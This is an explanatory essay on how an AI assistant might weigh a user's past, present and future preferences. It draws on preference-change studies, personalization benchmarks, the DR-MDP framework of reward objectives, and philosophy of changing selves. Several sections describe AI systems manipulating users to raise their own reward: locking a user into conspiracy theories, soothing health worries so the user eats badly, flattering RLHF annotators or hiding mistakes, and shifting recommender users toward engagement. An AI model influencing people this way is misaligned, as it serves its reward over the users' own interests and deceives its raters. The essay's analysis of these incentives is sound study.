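More choices help to rule out luck. If nothing about Alice had changed, she would still choose ten or fewer walks in twenty evenings about 2% of the time. At that rate, an assistant that tracked fifty such preferences would raise about one false alarm a month.

How seriously to take the alarm depends on how often preferences change. Suppose that one preference in twenty disappears in a given month, and that Alice is choosing as carefully as before. Ten walks in twenty evenings is about 11 times as likely if her preference has gone as if it hasn't, so the odds that it has gone are

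(1/19) × 11 ≈ 0.58

or a probability of about 37%. Despite the striking fall in her walks, the assistant should still think it more likely that she prefers them.

To tell a lost preference from carelessness, the assistant can look at Alice's other choices. Suppose she has chosen fruit over cake 88% of the time, which is a utility difference of 2 when b is 1. If she has only stopped caring about walks, she should still choose fruit 88% of the time, but if she is choosing everything at random, that should drop to 50% too. The comparison works best with choices she makes at the same time of day, since she may be careless only when she is tired.

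An assistant could test whether Alice is paying attention by including a question with an obvious answer, or by asking the same question twice within a few minutes, when a real change of mind is unlikely. Her reasons also help distinguish a change in her circumstances from a change in what she likes. If she says that her knee hurts or that it has rained all month, she may still like walks as much as before.

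A wish can also be real but brief. Alice might want television for three weeks because she is enjoying a series, and during those weeks her choices would be as consistent as those of someone who had given up walking. The assistant could wait to see whether she starts walking again, but if she doesn't, it will have been serving a wish she no longer had.

### Moral judgements that changed within days

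*Moral Change or Noise?* measured how often people reverse themselves on a serious question. The researchers asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions gave eight features of each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life the transplant would add, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Sessions were about two days apart and took around 22 minutes.

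Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order each time so that people would not recognise them. In the two easiest of the six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest, four favoured each.

On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The 20% is larger than it looks, because someone who answered by coin toss at each of six showings would depart from their more common answer only about 34% of the time. The figures combine repeats within a session with repeats days apart, so they don't show how much of the inconsistency arose within 22 minutes, when it was almost certainly noise.

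Participants were less consistent on comparisons they found difficult, and those who weighed more features were less consistent than those who weighed few. The researchers take this as evidence that the reversals were not just random noise. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for that, because the choice model predicts it even for someone whose preferences never change. With b at 1, such a person chooses the lower-utility option about 12% of the time when the utilities differ by 2, and about 38% of the time when they differ by 0.5.

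The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) to each participant's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from different sessions agreed about new pairs of patients. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). They divided participants into four groups, according to whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median.

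The 147 people who were stable on both measures tended to rely more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them, as did the 49 whose answers were stable but whose models were not. Another 55 gave unstable answers but had stable models. For the remaining 153, who were unstable on both measures, the weights on the features shifted considerably from session to session. Some of that shift may be noise, since a model fitted to 60 inconsistent answers will come out differently each time even if the person's priorities stay the same.

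Less stable participants were harder to predict. Small neural networks, each trained on one participant's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The researchers also trained GPT-2, an old language model, on everyone's answers together. It made more errors overall, but the gap between the two groups was 5 points. When the researchers trained networks on a single session and tested them on later ones, errors for the least stable group clearly increased with time in three of the four cases.

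The people who simplified may have grown tired and stopped reading most of the features, in which case their early answers are the better guide for a system. Or practice may have shown them what they cared about, which would favour their late answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

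The reasons people give can also be unreliable. At the end of the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the most stable answers reported being influenced by more features than their choices suggested. The study also lasted only days, and its participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions, so it is weak evidence of how doctors' judgements change over a career.

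### Preferences that people form while answering

Both explanations of Alice's record assume that she has a definite preference, which her choices reveal more or less clearly. But many psychologists think that people often construct their preferences as they choose. *Moral Change or Noise?* draws on this research, including 1999 work by Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely, to suggest that people may start with a complicated way of deciding and simplify it as they make more choices. Few participants can have had a settled view beforehand on how many years of life outweigh a violent crime.

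Someone whose preference is still forming may give inconsistent answers without having changed their mind or made an error. Averaging their early answers would then produce a view they never held, so it is better to wait, or to show them that they gave two different answers to the same question and ask what they think. But an assistant that keeps asking may help create the stable preference it later records.

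Constructed preferences are more of a problem for kidney allocation than for Alice's walks. She has taken hundreds of walks and knows what they are like, whereas most people have never had to choose between two patients.

### How well people foresee their own changes

An assistant might ask Alice whether she expects a wish to last. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The end of history illusion*, give a reason to treat her answer with caution. They asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past decade or would change over the next. They compared the predictions of people at each age with the memories of people ten years older. If both were accurate, the change 30-year-olds expect should match the change 40-year-olds remember. At every age, people tended to expect less change than those ten years older remembered.

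Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, soon objected that the finding relied on memory, with no data on actual change. If 40-year-olds exaggerate how different they were at 30, they will report more change than 30-year-olds predict, even when the predictions are right. One of the studies behind the finding partly avoided this problem by asking for simple facts that people should remember, such as the name of their favourite band.

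Those simple facts led the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg to another objection, which Berreby reported on the website Big Think. Suppose that each of Alice's five favourite things, such as her favourite food or band, has a 30% chance of changing within ten years. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, yet the chance that at least one will change is 83%. She can therefore predict no change in each one and still expect some change overall, without making a mistake. According to Berreby, only the study of personality compared like with like.

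Following the same people over time is a better test. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used a survey that questioned American adults three times, about nine years apart. In the middle round, people rated their present satisfaction with life, recalled what it had been ten years earlier and predicted what it would be ten years later. Harris and Busseri compared these ratings with the same people's ratings from the first and third rounds. Most people were accurate or expected too much change.

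Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed the same data and concluded that people systematically underestimate future change. In *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, Busseri and Harris (2020) stood by their original finding and reported that Quoidbach and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the critics' focus on average trends. Averages can hide change. If half of a group becomes two points happier and the other half two points less happy, the average stays the same.

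Later research has repeatedly found that people report more past change than they expect in future, at least in Western samples, and Americans seem especially prone to this (Young, 2021, *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change*). That pattern is well supported, but it is less clear that the error lies in the predictions. The longitudinal dispute is also about life satisfaction, which is not a preference, so it bears only indirectly on whether Alice will still want walks. Her assurance that she will always want them is good evidence of what she wants now but weaker evidence of what she will want in ten years, so an assistant has reason to check again occasionally.

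### Whether assistants drop an outdated preference

Recent tests have examined how language models handle preferences that fade or expire. One of them, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), draws on more than a million interactions with social media posts over 30 days. It traces 1,554 sustained interests and sorts them by how they changed over time. Users kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% faded, 8% were new and growing, and 1% were short bursts.

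These proportions could help an assistant decide how readily to believe in a change. If Alice's preferences disappeared at a rate of 13% a month instead of 5%, the same twenty evenings would make it 62% likely that she had stopped preferring walks, instead of 37%. But the 200 users in the test are synthetic. To protect privacy, the creators of the underlying dataset pooled the histories of about ten real people with similar interests and drew each artificial user from such a pool. An interest might therefore seem to fade because the history switches from one person's activity to another's. The 1% figure probably understates passing interests, because the count includes only sustained ones. And 30 days is too short to show whether an interest that fades will return.

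The test's rules also define in advance what counts as noise. Jiang and colleagues treat isolated contradictions as noise and accept a long-term preference only after repeated evidence. An explicit action such as a like earns one point, and an implicit one such as lingering on a post earns half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, whereas a short-term wish needs only 3. The rules are sensible, but a model that scores well has matched the rules, which may differ from what any person wanted.

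One part of the test checks whether a system's answers still rely on a short-term preference after it has expired. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 79.9% when it worked from a written summary of the user that it had updated over time, though it still used the outdated preference in 25.7% of cases. With the user's full history in its prompt, it scored 73.1%. It did worst with a memory that stored separate facts and retrieved those closest to the question, scoring 56.9% and using the outdated preference in 51.4% of cases. Agents that searched the history themselves, running on GPT-5.5 and two of Anthropic's Claude models, scored about 65% and relied on outdated preferences in 37% to 40% of cases.

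In typical failures, the assistant brought up a cruise the user had finished planning or Spanish practice the user had given up. The retrieved facts were on the right subject but did not show that they had lapsed. A better search would therefore not be enough. The records also need dates, evidence against each preference and, where possible, the conditions under which it should end. With a note that Alice wants television "until the series finishes", the assistant would not have to infer from her behaviour when that wish had ended.

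### Acting on a preference or checking it

An assistant that is unsure whether Alice's wishes have changed doesn't have to decide at once. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies what people would like it to do instead. In the paper's example, a user's preference is established, becomes uncertain and is then revised. She first tells the assistant that she likes savoury food, later mentions the bakeries she has been trying, and finally says that she now enjoys sweet things.

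The researchers showed people 500 dialogues in five languages and asked them to choose between replies. When a preference was established, 90.4% of choices went to a reply that acted on it. When the preference was uncertain, only 8.5% of choices went to that kind of reply. The rest were split almost evenly between a question about what the user wanted, a check that the old preference still held, and a reply that offered several options. After a preference was revised, only 6.2% of choices favoured acting on the old one, but people did not agree on an alternative. The most popular reply, which openly updated the preference, received 26.2% of choices.

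Dey and colleagues then tested eight language models on 25,006 turns of conversation with 250 invented people. A language model wrote a plan for each person, including any "drift events". For each event, the plan specified the old preference, the new one, the session after which the preference changed and how openly the person signalled the change. Another model played the person and showed the change through small details, such as mentioning that they had read most of a book before six in the morning. About 10% of the people had no drift events and served as a control.

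Given four possible replies, two of them suitable, the models chose a suitable one 82% to 90% of the time, depending on the state of the preference. When they wrote their own replies, they took a suitable approach in 83.1% of cases where the preference was established, but only 36.9% where it was uncertain and 47.9% where the user had revised it. When they failed, it was usually because they still acted on the remembered preference.

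When the researchers told the models which approach to use, they carried it out on 95% of turns. Giving them an accurate record of the person's preferences made almost no difference, and examples of good replies made them more cautious even when the preference was settled. Training helped more. Standard reinforcement learning raised the average for four smaller models from 48.0% to 55.5%. Adding a reward for internal signs that a model was choosing the approach people preferred raised it to 65.5%.

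The researchers planted the changes, so they knew exactly when each preference changed, which makes the scoring precise. Nobody knows this about a real user, who may change gradually, deny having changed, or change back. The no-drift control could show how often a model wrongly infers a change, but the main results don't give that rate because they compare models, languages and states of preference, not users with and without drift.

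### Resisting pressure and accepting change

A system that accepts changes easily may also accept false ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, call the result persona drift, meaning that a model's picture of the user gradually departs from what the user has established. Their system, CORE, keeps a probability for each possible value of a preference. After every message it decides whether to commit the new evidence to this record, defer it until something clearer arrives, or ignore it. The new probability of a value v is proportional to

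old probability × exp(g × Δ)

where Δ is how strongly the message supports v, and g is how far the system trusts the message. If the system defers or ignores the evidence, g is 0 and the record stays as it was.

Suppose the record gives walks a probability of 0.8 and television 0.2, and a message supports television with a Δ of 2 but doesn't mention walks. With g at 1, the probability of television rises to 0.65, so one message makes television more likely than walks. With g at 0.5 it rises to 0.40, and with g at 0 it stays at 0.2.

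Zhang and colleagues tested CORE with simulated conversations that first establish a preference, then add ambiguous hints, and finally press the user's assistant to abandon it, for instance by appealing to authority or urgency. A version of CORE built on a small Llama model kept the established preference in 80.8% of cases, compared with 71.9% for the strongest rival system. When reliable evidence called for a new or confirmed preference, CORE's record was correct 71.7% of the time, only slightly better than the rival's 68.8%.

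In a separate test of reversals, CORE adopted an explicit and lasting change at once. It deferred a tentative change until the user confirmed it, and did not let an exception for one task overwrite the general preference. The researchers acknowledge that this caution may delay a genuine change that the user expresses weakly. They also say their benchmark cannot determine when a real user has changed a long-term preference.

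People rarely announce whether a change is permanent, but an assistant can ask. When Alice picks television on a night she would usually walk, the assistant may learn more by asking "Just tonight, or from now on?" than by silently watching her for the next twenty evenings. It should ask only when the answer would change what it does, since participants in Dey and colleagues' study overwhelmingly preferred an assistant that acted on settled preferences without checking. If she says "from now on", the assistant should record the date of her answer and be ready to ask again, because she may be as poor as anyone else at predicting how long a wish will last.

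## When past, present and future wishes conflict, which should count?

Suppose Alice answers "from now on". The assistant then knows that her wish has changed, but it also has her standing instruction to refuse this kind of request. More data won't resolve the conflict, because the assistant already knows what she wanted in March, when she gave the instruction, and what she wants now, in June. It needs a rule for how much each wish should count. If it can influence what she comes to want, the rule must also cover wishes she doesn't have yet.

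### Rewards that can change

Carroll and colleagues compare such rules using a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. Like an ordinary Markov decision process, it has a set of states S and a set of actions A. It adds a set Θ of cognitive states that the person could be in, and each θ in Θ has its own reward function, Rθ(s, a, s′). The transition function

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. The system can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it.

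We can call each θ one of the person's "selves". Any self can score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, someone who hates the idea of manipulation can give a low score to a future in which they are manipulated and happy about it. If a single policy has the highest expected total score according to every self the person could come to have, the system should presumably follow it. If no policy does, the DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous".

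Bob's case is ambiguous. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing keeps him in his natural state or returns him to it. In his natural state, Bob scores a step at 10 if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him the theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores a step at −100 if the system does nothing and 100 if it shows him the theories. The best policy by his natural scores is never to show the theories, even after he has come to like them, while the best policy by his scores as a conspiracy theorist is always to show them.

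Suppose the system starts with natural Bob and adds up the scores he gives as he lives through each step. Over H steps, doing nothing gives a total of 10H. Showing him conspiracies every time scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but influencing him scores higher over three (100 against 30), and the gap widens the further ahead the system plans.

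A score much lower than −100 for that first step might better reflect natural Bob's dread of becoming a conspiracy theorist, but the other Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the two Bobs' scores also assumes that they use the same scale, which nobody has shown.

### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

A system that uses only Bob's initial standards can't raise its score by changing those standards. It leaves Bob alone if he starts in his natural state, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it learns his reward function, its best policy is to keep him one. If he lost interest, it would draw him back in, whatever he wanted by then. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system on Bob's latest wishes may not release him, because if it has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same.

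A system that follows someone's initial wishes can also turn them into a person who rejects those wishes. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry makes him unhappy, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to write, but he would then come to hate the life and rate it −10 at every step. The assistant gets him writing anyway and never lets him stop, because this misery doesn't matter by his initial standards.

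Relying on Derek's or Bob's final judgement has the opposite fault, because the system can win Bob over first and then get his approval. Even with only one step, the system earns 100 by the changed Bob's judgement if it shows him conspiracies, but 10 if it leaves him alone.

The numbers alone may not be enough to find the right answer. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but once energised she would be glad of the nudge and want more of them, even when tired. Her case has the same states, actions and scores as Bob's, so any formula that uses only these must treat the two alike. Yet many people who think the system should leave Bob alone will think the trainer should nudge Diana. A critic could reply that the model should include whatever makes conspiracy theories worse than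 exercise, such as the fact that they are false. That would separate Bob from Diana, but designers can hardly list every such consideration for an assistant that people use for everything.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, shown in the table in simplified notation. Here r(θ, t) is the score that self θ gives to step t, and θ₀, θₜ and θ_H are the person's selves at the start, at step t and at the end. The term pₜ(θ) is the probability that the person would have self θ at step t if the system did nothing, and V(θ, π) is the total score that self θ expects from policy π. For every objective except ParetoUD, the system maximises the expected value of the formula.

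| Objective | Formula | Motive | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ r(θₜ, t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | The system gains by creating selves that give higher scores |
| Final reward | Σₜ r(θ_H, t) | People often judge best in hindsight | The system has to win over only the last self |
| Initial reward | Σₜ r(θ₀, t) | A system that ignores later selves should have no reason to change them | It can lock Bob in and make Derek miserable |
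| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ pₜ(θ) r(θ, t) | People should develop as they would have without the system | It gives up on helping them develop better than that, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the person's development unchanged | Present scores are safe to use if the system can't alter the judge | It rules out influence that does people good, as in teaching or therapy |
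| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the current step only | A system that ignores the future won't plan to change anyone | It is less capable, and can still change people for an immediate gain |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ r(φ, t), where φ is one chosen self | One self judges correctly | Somebody has to choose φ, and satisfying φ may still turn the person into someone else |
| ParetoUD | V(θ, π) ≥ V(θ, inaction) for every θ, with π Pareto efficient | The system should help only in ways that every self accepts | Often only inaction qualifies |

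Developers already build systems that resemble some of these objectives, usually without deciding whose wishes should count. A recommender trained to collect clicks over time resembles real-time reward, because each click comes from the person as they are at that moment. RLHF is closer to final reward, since annotators compare answers after reading them. A model can do well under RLHF by flattering the annotators or hiding its mistakes. These matches are rough because they depend on what counts as a "step" and who gives the feedback.

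The privileged objective would be attractive if designers could work out what a person would want at their wisest. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should aim for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to discover those wishes. A system could infer them from the person's actual, biased answers, which requires a nearly perfect model of the biases. Or someone could put the person in an ideal frame of mind and ask, but nobody can reach that state.

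### Why agreement between selves permits so little

ParetoUD avoids choosing between a person's selves. It limits the system to "unambiguously desirable" policies, those that every self the person could become considers at least as good as the system doing nothing. The system then picks a Pareto efficient policy from this group, meaning that no other policy in the group is better for one self without being worse for another.

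The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career he or she took up, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

For Bob, the rule permits only inaction. Natural Bob values every step with conspiracies 110 less than a step without them, so even one such step fails the test. Derek's assistant must stay quiet too, because it is blocked by the unhappy poet, a self who will never exist unless the assistant creates him. Each new way of changing someone adds another self with a veto, so the rule becomes more restrictive as a system gains more ways to change people.

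"Doing nothing" can also be hard to define. A news feed, for example, has to show something. In their model of a feed, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Whichever option counts as inaction has a large advantage, because it doesn't need approval from the person's past, present or future selves.

They conclude that designers must choose between adding value cautiously, at the risk of favouring inaction, and making contested judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose wishes count. Their examples are tiny and use scores they chose themselves, so the examples show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The model also can't directly express what a person wants to become, because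 its reward functions don't score the change from one self to another. Alice was partly expressing such a wish in March when she asked the assistant not to let her later wishes prevail.

### Parfit on wishes that have passed

Derek's story is based on Parfit's own life. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) recalls that from age 7 to 24 he wanted above all to be a poet. He knew other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. He did stop, though he never decided poetry was any less worthwhile. He asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and thinks most people would find that hard to believe.

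Many past desires are easier to dismiss because people wanted those things only if they would still want them later. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. But Parfit also imagines spending fifty years paying to protect Venice, wanting the city to be saved and wanting to help save it, whether or not he goes on caring. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring. If a desire's strength and duration both count, his fifty-year desire might outweigh everything he wants in the few years he has left, and it would be irrational for him to stop paying.

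He is arguing against the theory that rational people should fulfil their desires over their whole lives, no matter when they have them. Its defenders must either accept the conclusion about Venice or admit that the timing of a desire matters. If they admit that, they have to explain why people should still give future desires as much weight as present ones. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper interprets Parfit as believing that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about, and doubts his argument for this.

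Parfit is more definite about desires that rest on values. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If the young man considers those future values worthless, Parfit thinks it would be irrational for him to give them the same weight as his present ones. Supposing that he will grow wiser doesn't change this, because if he knows which values he will hold and believes they will be better justified, he has in effect adopted them already. If he instead expects the change to be a corruption, he should trust his younger self.

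### Judging a life by living it

Derek and the young man each expect one particular change, but in other cases what a person comes to want depends on what they choose. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry, and will prefer being married if they stay single. This person can't decide by following their future preference, because whichever option they choose, they will prefer the other.

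Bykvist argues that what counts is how you feel about a life while you are leading it. Suppose that if you married, you would rate marriage −2 and single life 0. If you stayed single, you would rate marriage 8 and single life 6. Bykvist compares the −2 you would give marriage while married with the 6 you would give single life while single. Staying single is therefore better for you, even though you would spend your life wishing you had married. The 8 you would give marriage while single doesn't count, because you would never have been married.

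The rule can even favour an alternative life when you would prefer your present life whichever of the two you led. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) gives an example. You would rate your present life 0 and the alternative −2, but if you led the alternative, you would rate your present life 8 and the alternative 6. You would prefer your present life either way, but you would be indifferent to it while leading it, whereas you would like the alternative while leading that. Bykvist accepts that the alternative is better for you and gives up the idea that preferences between lives determine which is better.

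Carroll and colleagues argue against real-time reward using an example with the same structure. The person's initial self values inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the self that influence creates values them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but the system gets a reward of 20 a step for influencing the person and only 5 for leaving them alone, so it keeps influencing them until the last step. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect what both selves want.

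Both views can be right, because they answer different questions. A life might be better for someone even though nobody is entitled to push them into it. Parfit similarly says that forcing people to do what is best for them can infringe their autonomy.

Bykvist's model also assumes that desires are already rational, autonomous and authentic, and that they stay the same throughout each life. Without the first assumption, the rule would favour making Bob a conspiracy theorist, since he would enjoy it, but applying that assumption requires somebody to decide whether his enjoyment is authentic. Because of the second assumption, the rule applies to choices between whole lives, not to conflicts between what Alice wants in March and what she wants in June.

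### A vote for every self

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group. *Choosing for changing selves I*, a summary of the idea, describes the current self as holding power on behalf of this group until the next self takes over. The current self may give its own values a bit more weight, but it has an obligation to the future selves who will live with its decisions. Past selves may have a claim too, if their sacrifices put the current self where it is.

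The proposal is to score each option with a weighted average,

U(option) = Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(option)

where uᵢ is how much self i values the option, and wᵢ is that self's weight. Suppose that in March Alice gives refusing the burger 10 and ordering it 0. In June she gives them 2 and 8, and next year, when she feels the effects on her health, she will give them 6 and 3. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, refusing wins by 5.2 to 4.6. If 0.1 of the weight moves from March to June, ordering wins by 5.4 to 4.4. The method makes the disagreement explicit, but the answer depends on the weights and on whether a 10 in March means the same as a 10 in June.

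Parfit used the young man to argue against equal weights, but his point is also an objection to Pettigrew, because giving any weight to values the young man finds contemptible makes him act partly for something he thinks worthless. Pettigrew could compare him to a voter who accepts that people he disagrees with also get a vote. Parfit's answer is that if the young man should doubt that his present values are the best, he should also give weight to the values of other sensible people, and it is hard to see why only his own selves should get a vote.

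The problem is worse if an assistant does the weighting, because it could influence who Alice becomes and then count her future selves' wishes as support for what it did. The weighting would be safer if it included only the selves she would have become without the assistant's influence, but then it would share the flaws of the natural shifts objective.

### Values a person can't yet appreciate

In his book, Pettigrew responds to the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices can't be made by this kind of calculation. Having a first child, for example, may teach a person something they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they care about most. Before the birth, they can't say how much being a parent will be worth to them, because they don't know what it will be like or what they will care about by then. Paul suggests that they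 can instead choose according to whether they want to discover who they would become.

Pettigrew replies that people can be uncertain about their future values just as they are about the weather. They can assign probabilities to the values they might come to have and average over them. That seems reasonable when many similar people have already made the choice, though their experience is only a rough guide to one person's future.

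Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who change their values on purpose. Someone who takes a class to learn to love classical music may still find the concerts dull, and she can't fully explain what she expects to gain. Callard argues that she is acting rationally, because she is trying to grasp a value that she knows she only partly understands. She hopes to outgrow her boredom, so a friend who told her to follow her present tastes would not be helping her.

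Aspiration is one way to distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. If Diana hired the trainer because she wanted to become someone who enjoys exercise, the nudges help with a change she is already working towards. Bob never set out to become a conspiracy theorist. The cases differ in who started the change and who does the work, and the DR-MDP represents neither. But a system could persuade someone to adopt an aspiration, so having one is only partial evidence that the change is the person's own.

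### Margo's directive

Doctors face a version of this problem when a patient's past and present wishes conflict and the patient can no longer reconcile them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, medical ethicists broadly agree that doctors must defer to patients who have the mental capacity to make their own decisions. An advance directive is a set of instructions that someone leaves in case they lose that capacity.

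*Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) retells the best-known example, from Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo had severe dementia, but a medical student who visited her called her "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin imagines that she had earlier signed a directive refusing any treatment beyond comfort care if she developed dementia, because she thought a life without self-awareness, among other things, would not be worth living. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

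Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. He thinks that critical interests matter more and that Margo can no longer form new ones, so the ones she had when she signed still count. He also thinks that respecting her autonomy means following the directive, because she could run her own life when she signed it and no longer can.

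Rebecca Dresser replies that Margo is now a happy woman who is interested in comfort and pleasure and has no use for a theory of her life as a whole. Margo may also have had little idea what dementia would be like for her when she signed. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes a blunt statement of the same view, that it is "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients.

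Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, takes a position between these two. She challenges Dworkin's assumption that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests, arguing that a person can value something without having a view of her whole life. A woman who can't remember last year may still care about being useful to others, and think she would be wrong to stop caring. She may need other people to work out how she can act on this value, but it is still hers, and it gives her present wishes an authority that a liking for sweets would not have.

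Jaworska's position is the most persuasive of the three because it makes the answer depend on what the patient can still do. It is also harder to apply, since carers must distinguish a patient's values from her habits when she may be unable to explain herself. If Margo has only pleasures left, Jaworska's argument gives no reason to set the directive aside, and the choice is again between Dworkin's position and Dresser's.

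Courts and hospitals have to decide such cases while philosophers still disagree. In 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court allowed doctors to act on a written request for euthanasia from a patient who had since developed severe dementia. Wijsbek (2022) notes in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* that the ruling provisionally ended the legal debate in the Netherlands. Shelton uses the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser to argue that directives should have less influence than people often assume over whether carers feed a person with dementia.

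### What Alice's assistant should do

An assistant that maximised initial reward would refuse Alice's burger tonight and every other night. One that maximised her final satisfaction might deliver it and also soothe her worries about her health. Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant that has learned in training that soothing these worries satisfies Alice more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her in March. ParetoUD seems more neutral, but for an assistant that places orders, doing nothing means no burger, so March Alice could veto the order but June Alice could not veto the refusal.

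Parfit's distinctions are more useful because they depend on why Alice's wish changed. She gave the instruction because she expected to want fast food later, so the assistant can't treat it like a lapsed wish to swim. But if she has since decided she used to care too much about her health, the instruction rests on a value she now rejects, and the assistant can set it aside.

Or her values may be the same, and the burger may appeal to her only because it is close. Parfit observes that people care less about things further in the future, and that their concern falls most steeply over the near future. A simple formula with this shape divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose the burger is worth 4 to Alice, and feeling better two days later is worth 10. A week beforehand, the burger counts for 4/8, or 0.5, and feeling better for 10/10, or 1. On the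 evening itself, the burger counts for 4 and feeling better for about 3.3. Her ranking reverses although nothing about her has changed, and it will reverse again when she thinks about next week. Parfit suggests that desires a person regrets having may deserve less weight or none. In March Alice plainly regretted her desire for the burger in advance, and the assistant can ask whether she still does.

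Other views give the assistant more reasons to ask Alice. Pettigrew would have it mention her past months of salads and the future self who will live with the results. Callard would care whether Alice is still trying to become someone who enjoys eating well, because if so, she should expect cravings along the way. Paul's worry hardly applies, because Alice knows what a burger is like.

Alice's instruction in March looks like one of Dworkin's critical interests, and the burger like an experiential one, but the assistant still shouldn't treat her like Margo, because Alice can remember what she asked for, weigh it again and explain why she has changed her mind. Doctors would have to accept a decision made by a patient in her position, even about treatment that could save her life, so an assistant has little justification for overruling her about dinner. It should remind her of the instruction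 once and then do as she asks.

She could have avoided some of this by saying in March how she might cancel the rule. Suppose they had agreed that a cancellation would take effect the next day. A day ahead, the burger counts for 2 and feeling better for 2.5, so a craving alone would not lead her to cancel the rule for tomorrow. If she cancelled anyway, the assistant would have good evidence that something more than the burger being close had changed her mind. The delay would protect her from an impulse without binding her to what she wanted in March. If she couldn't wait, she could still order the burger herself.

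## What keeps a system from changing the person to suit itself?

A one-day delay protects Alice from a craving, but not from an assistant that gradually makes her want to cancel the rule. Suppose a company trains the assistant to earn high ratings from her after dinner. The assistant can raise her ratings by finding meals she likes better or by making her easier to please. Burgers arrive hot in ten minutes and good salads often arrive late, so Alice will give higher ratings if she loves burgers than if she loves salads. If remarks such as "one burger won't hurt" lead to higher ratings later, training will make such remarks more frequent, even if nobody programs the assistant to change her tastes.

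Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that a recommender may gain by moving users towards subjects it has more content about, or towards strong preferences, which can produce more engagement than mild ones. A system rewarded for satisfying a person's later wishes gets the same reward whether it produced those wishes or the person already had them.

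### Influence compared with doing nothing

Alice's tastes would change over a year even without an assistant, so a definition of influence needs something to compare with. In their work on the DR-MDP, which lets a system's actions change a person's reward function, Carroll and colleagues compare with inaction. Let ξ = (θ₀, θ₁, …) be the sequence of cognitive states that Alice passes through. A policy π influences her if

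P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | inaction)

or, in words, if it makes some sequence more or less likely than it would have been had the system done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best for that objective influences her.

This definition doesn't require intent. A system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible would have an influence incentive if random actions happened to change people. The definition also covers changes that benefit people, so finding an influence incentive doesn't prove harm, but it is a reason to look closer.

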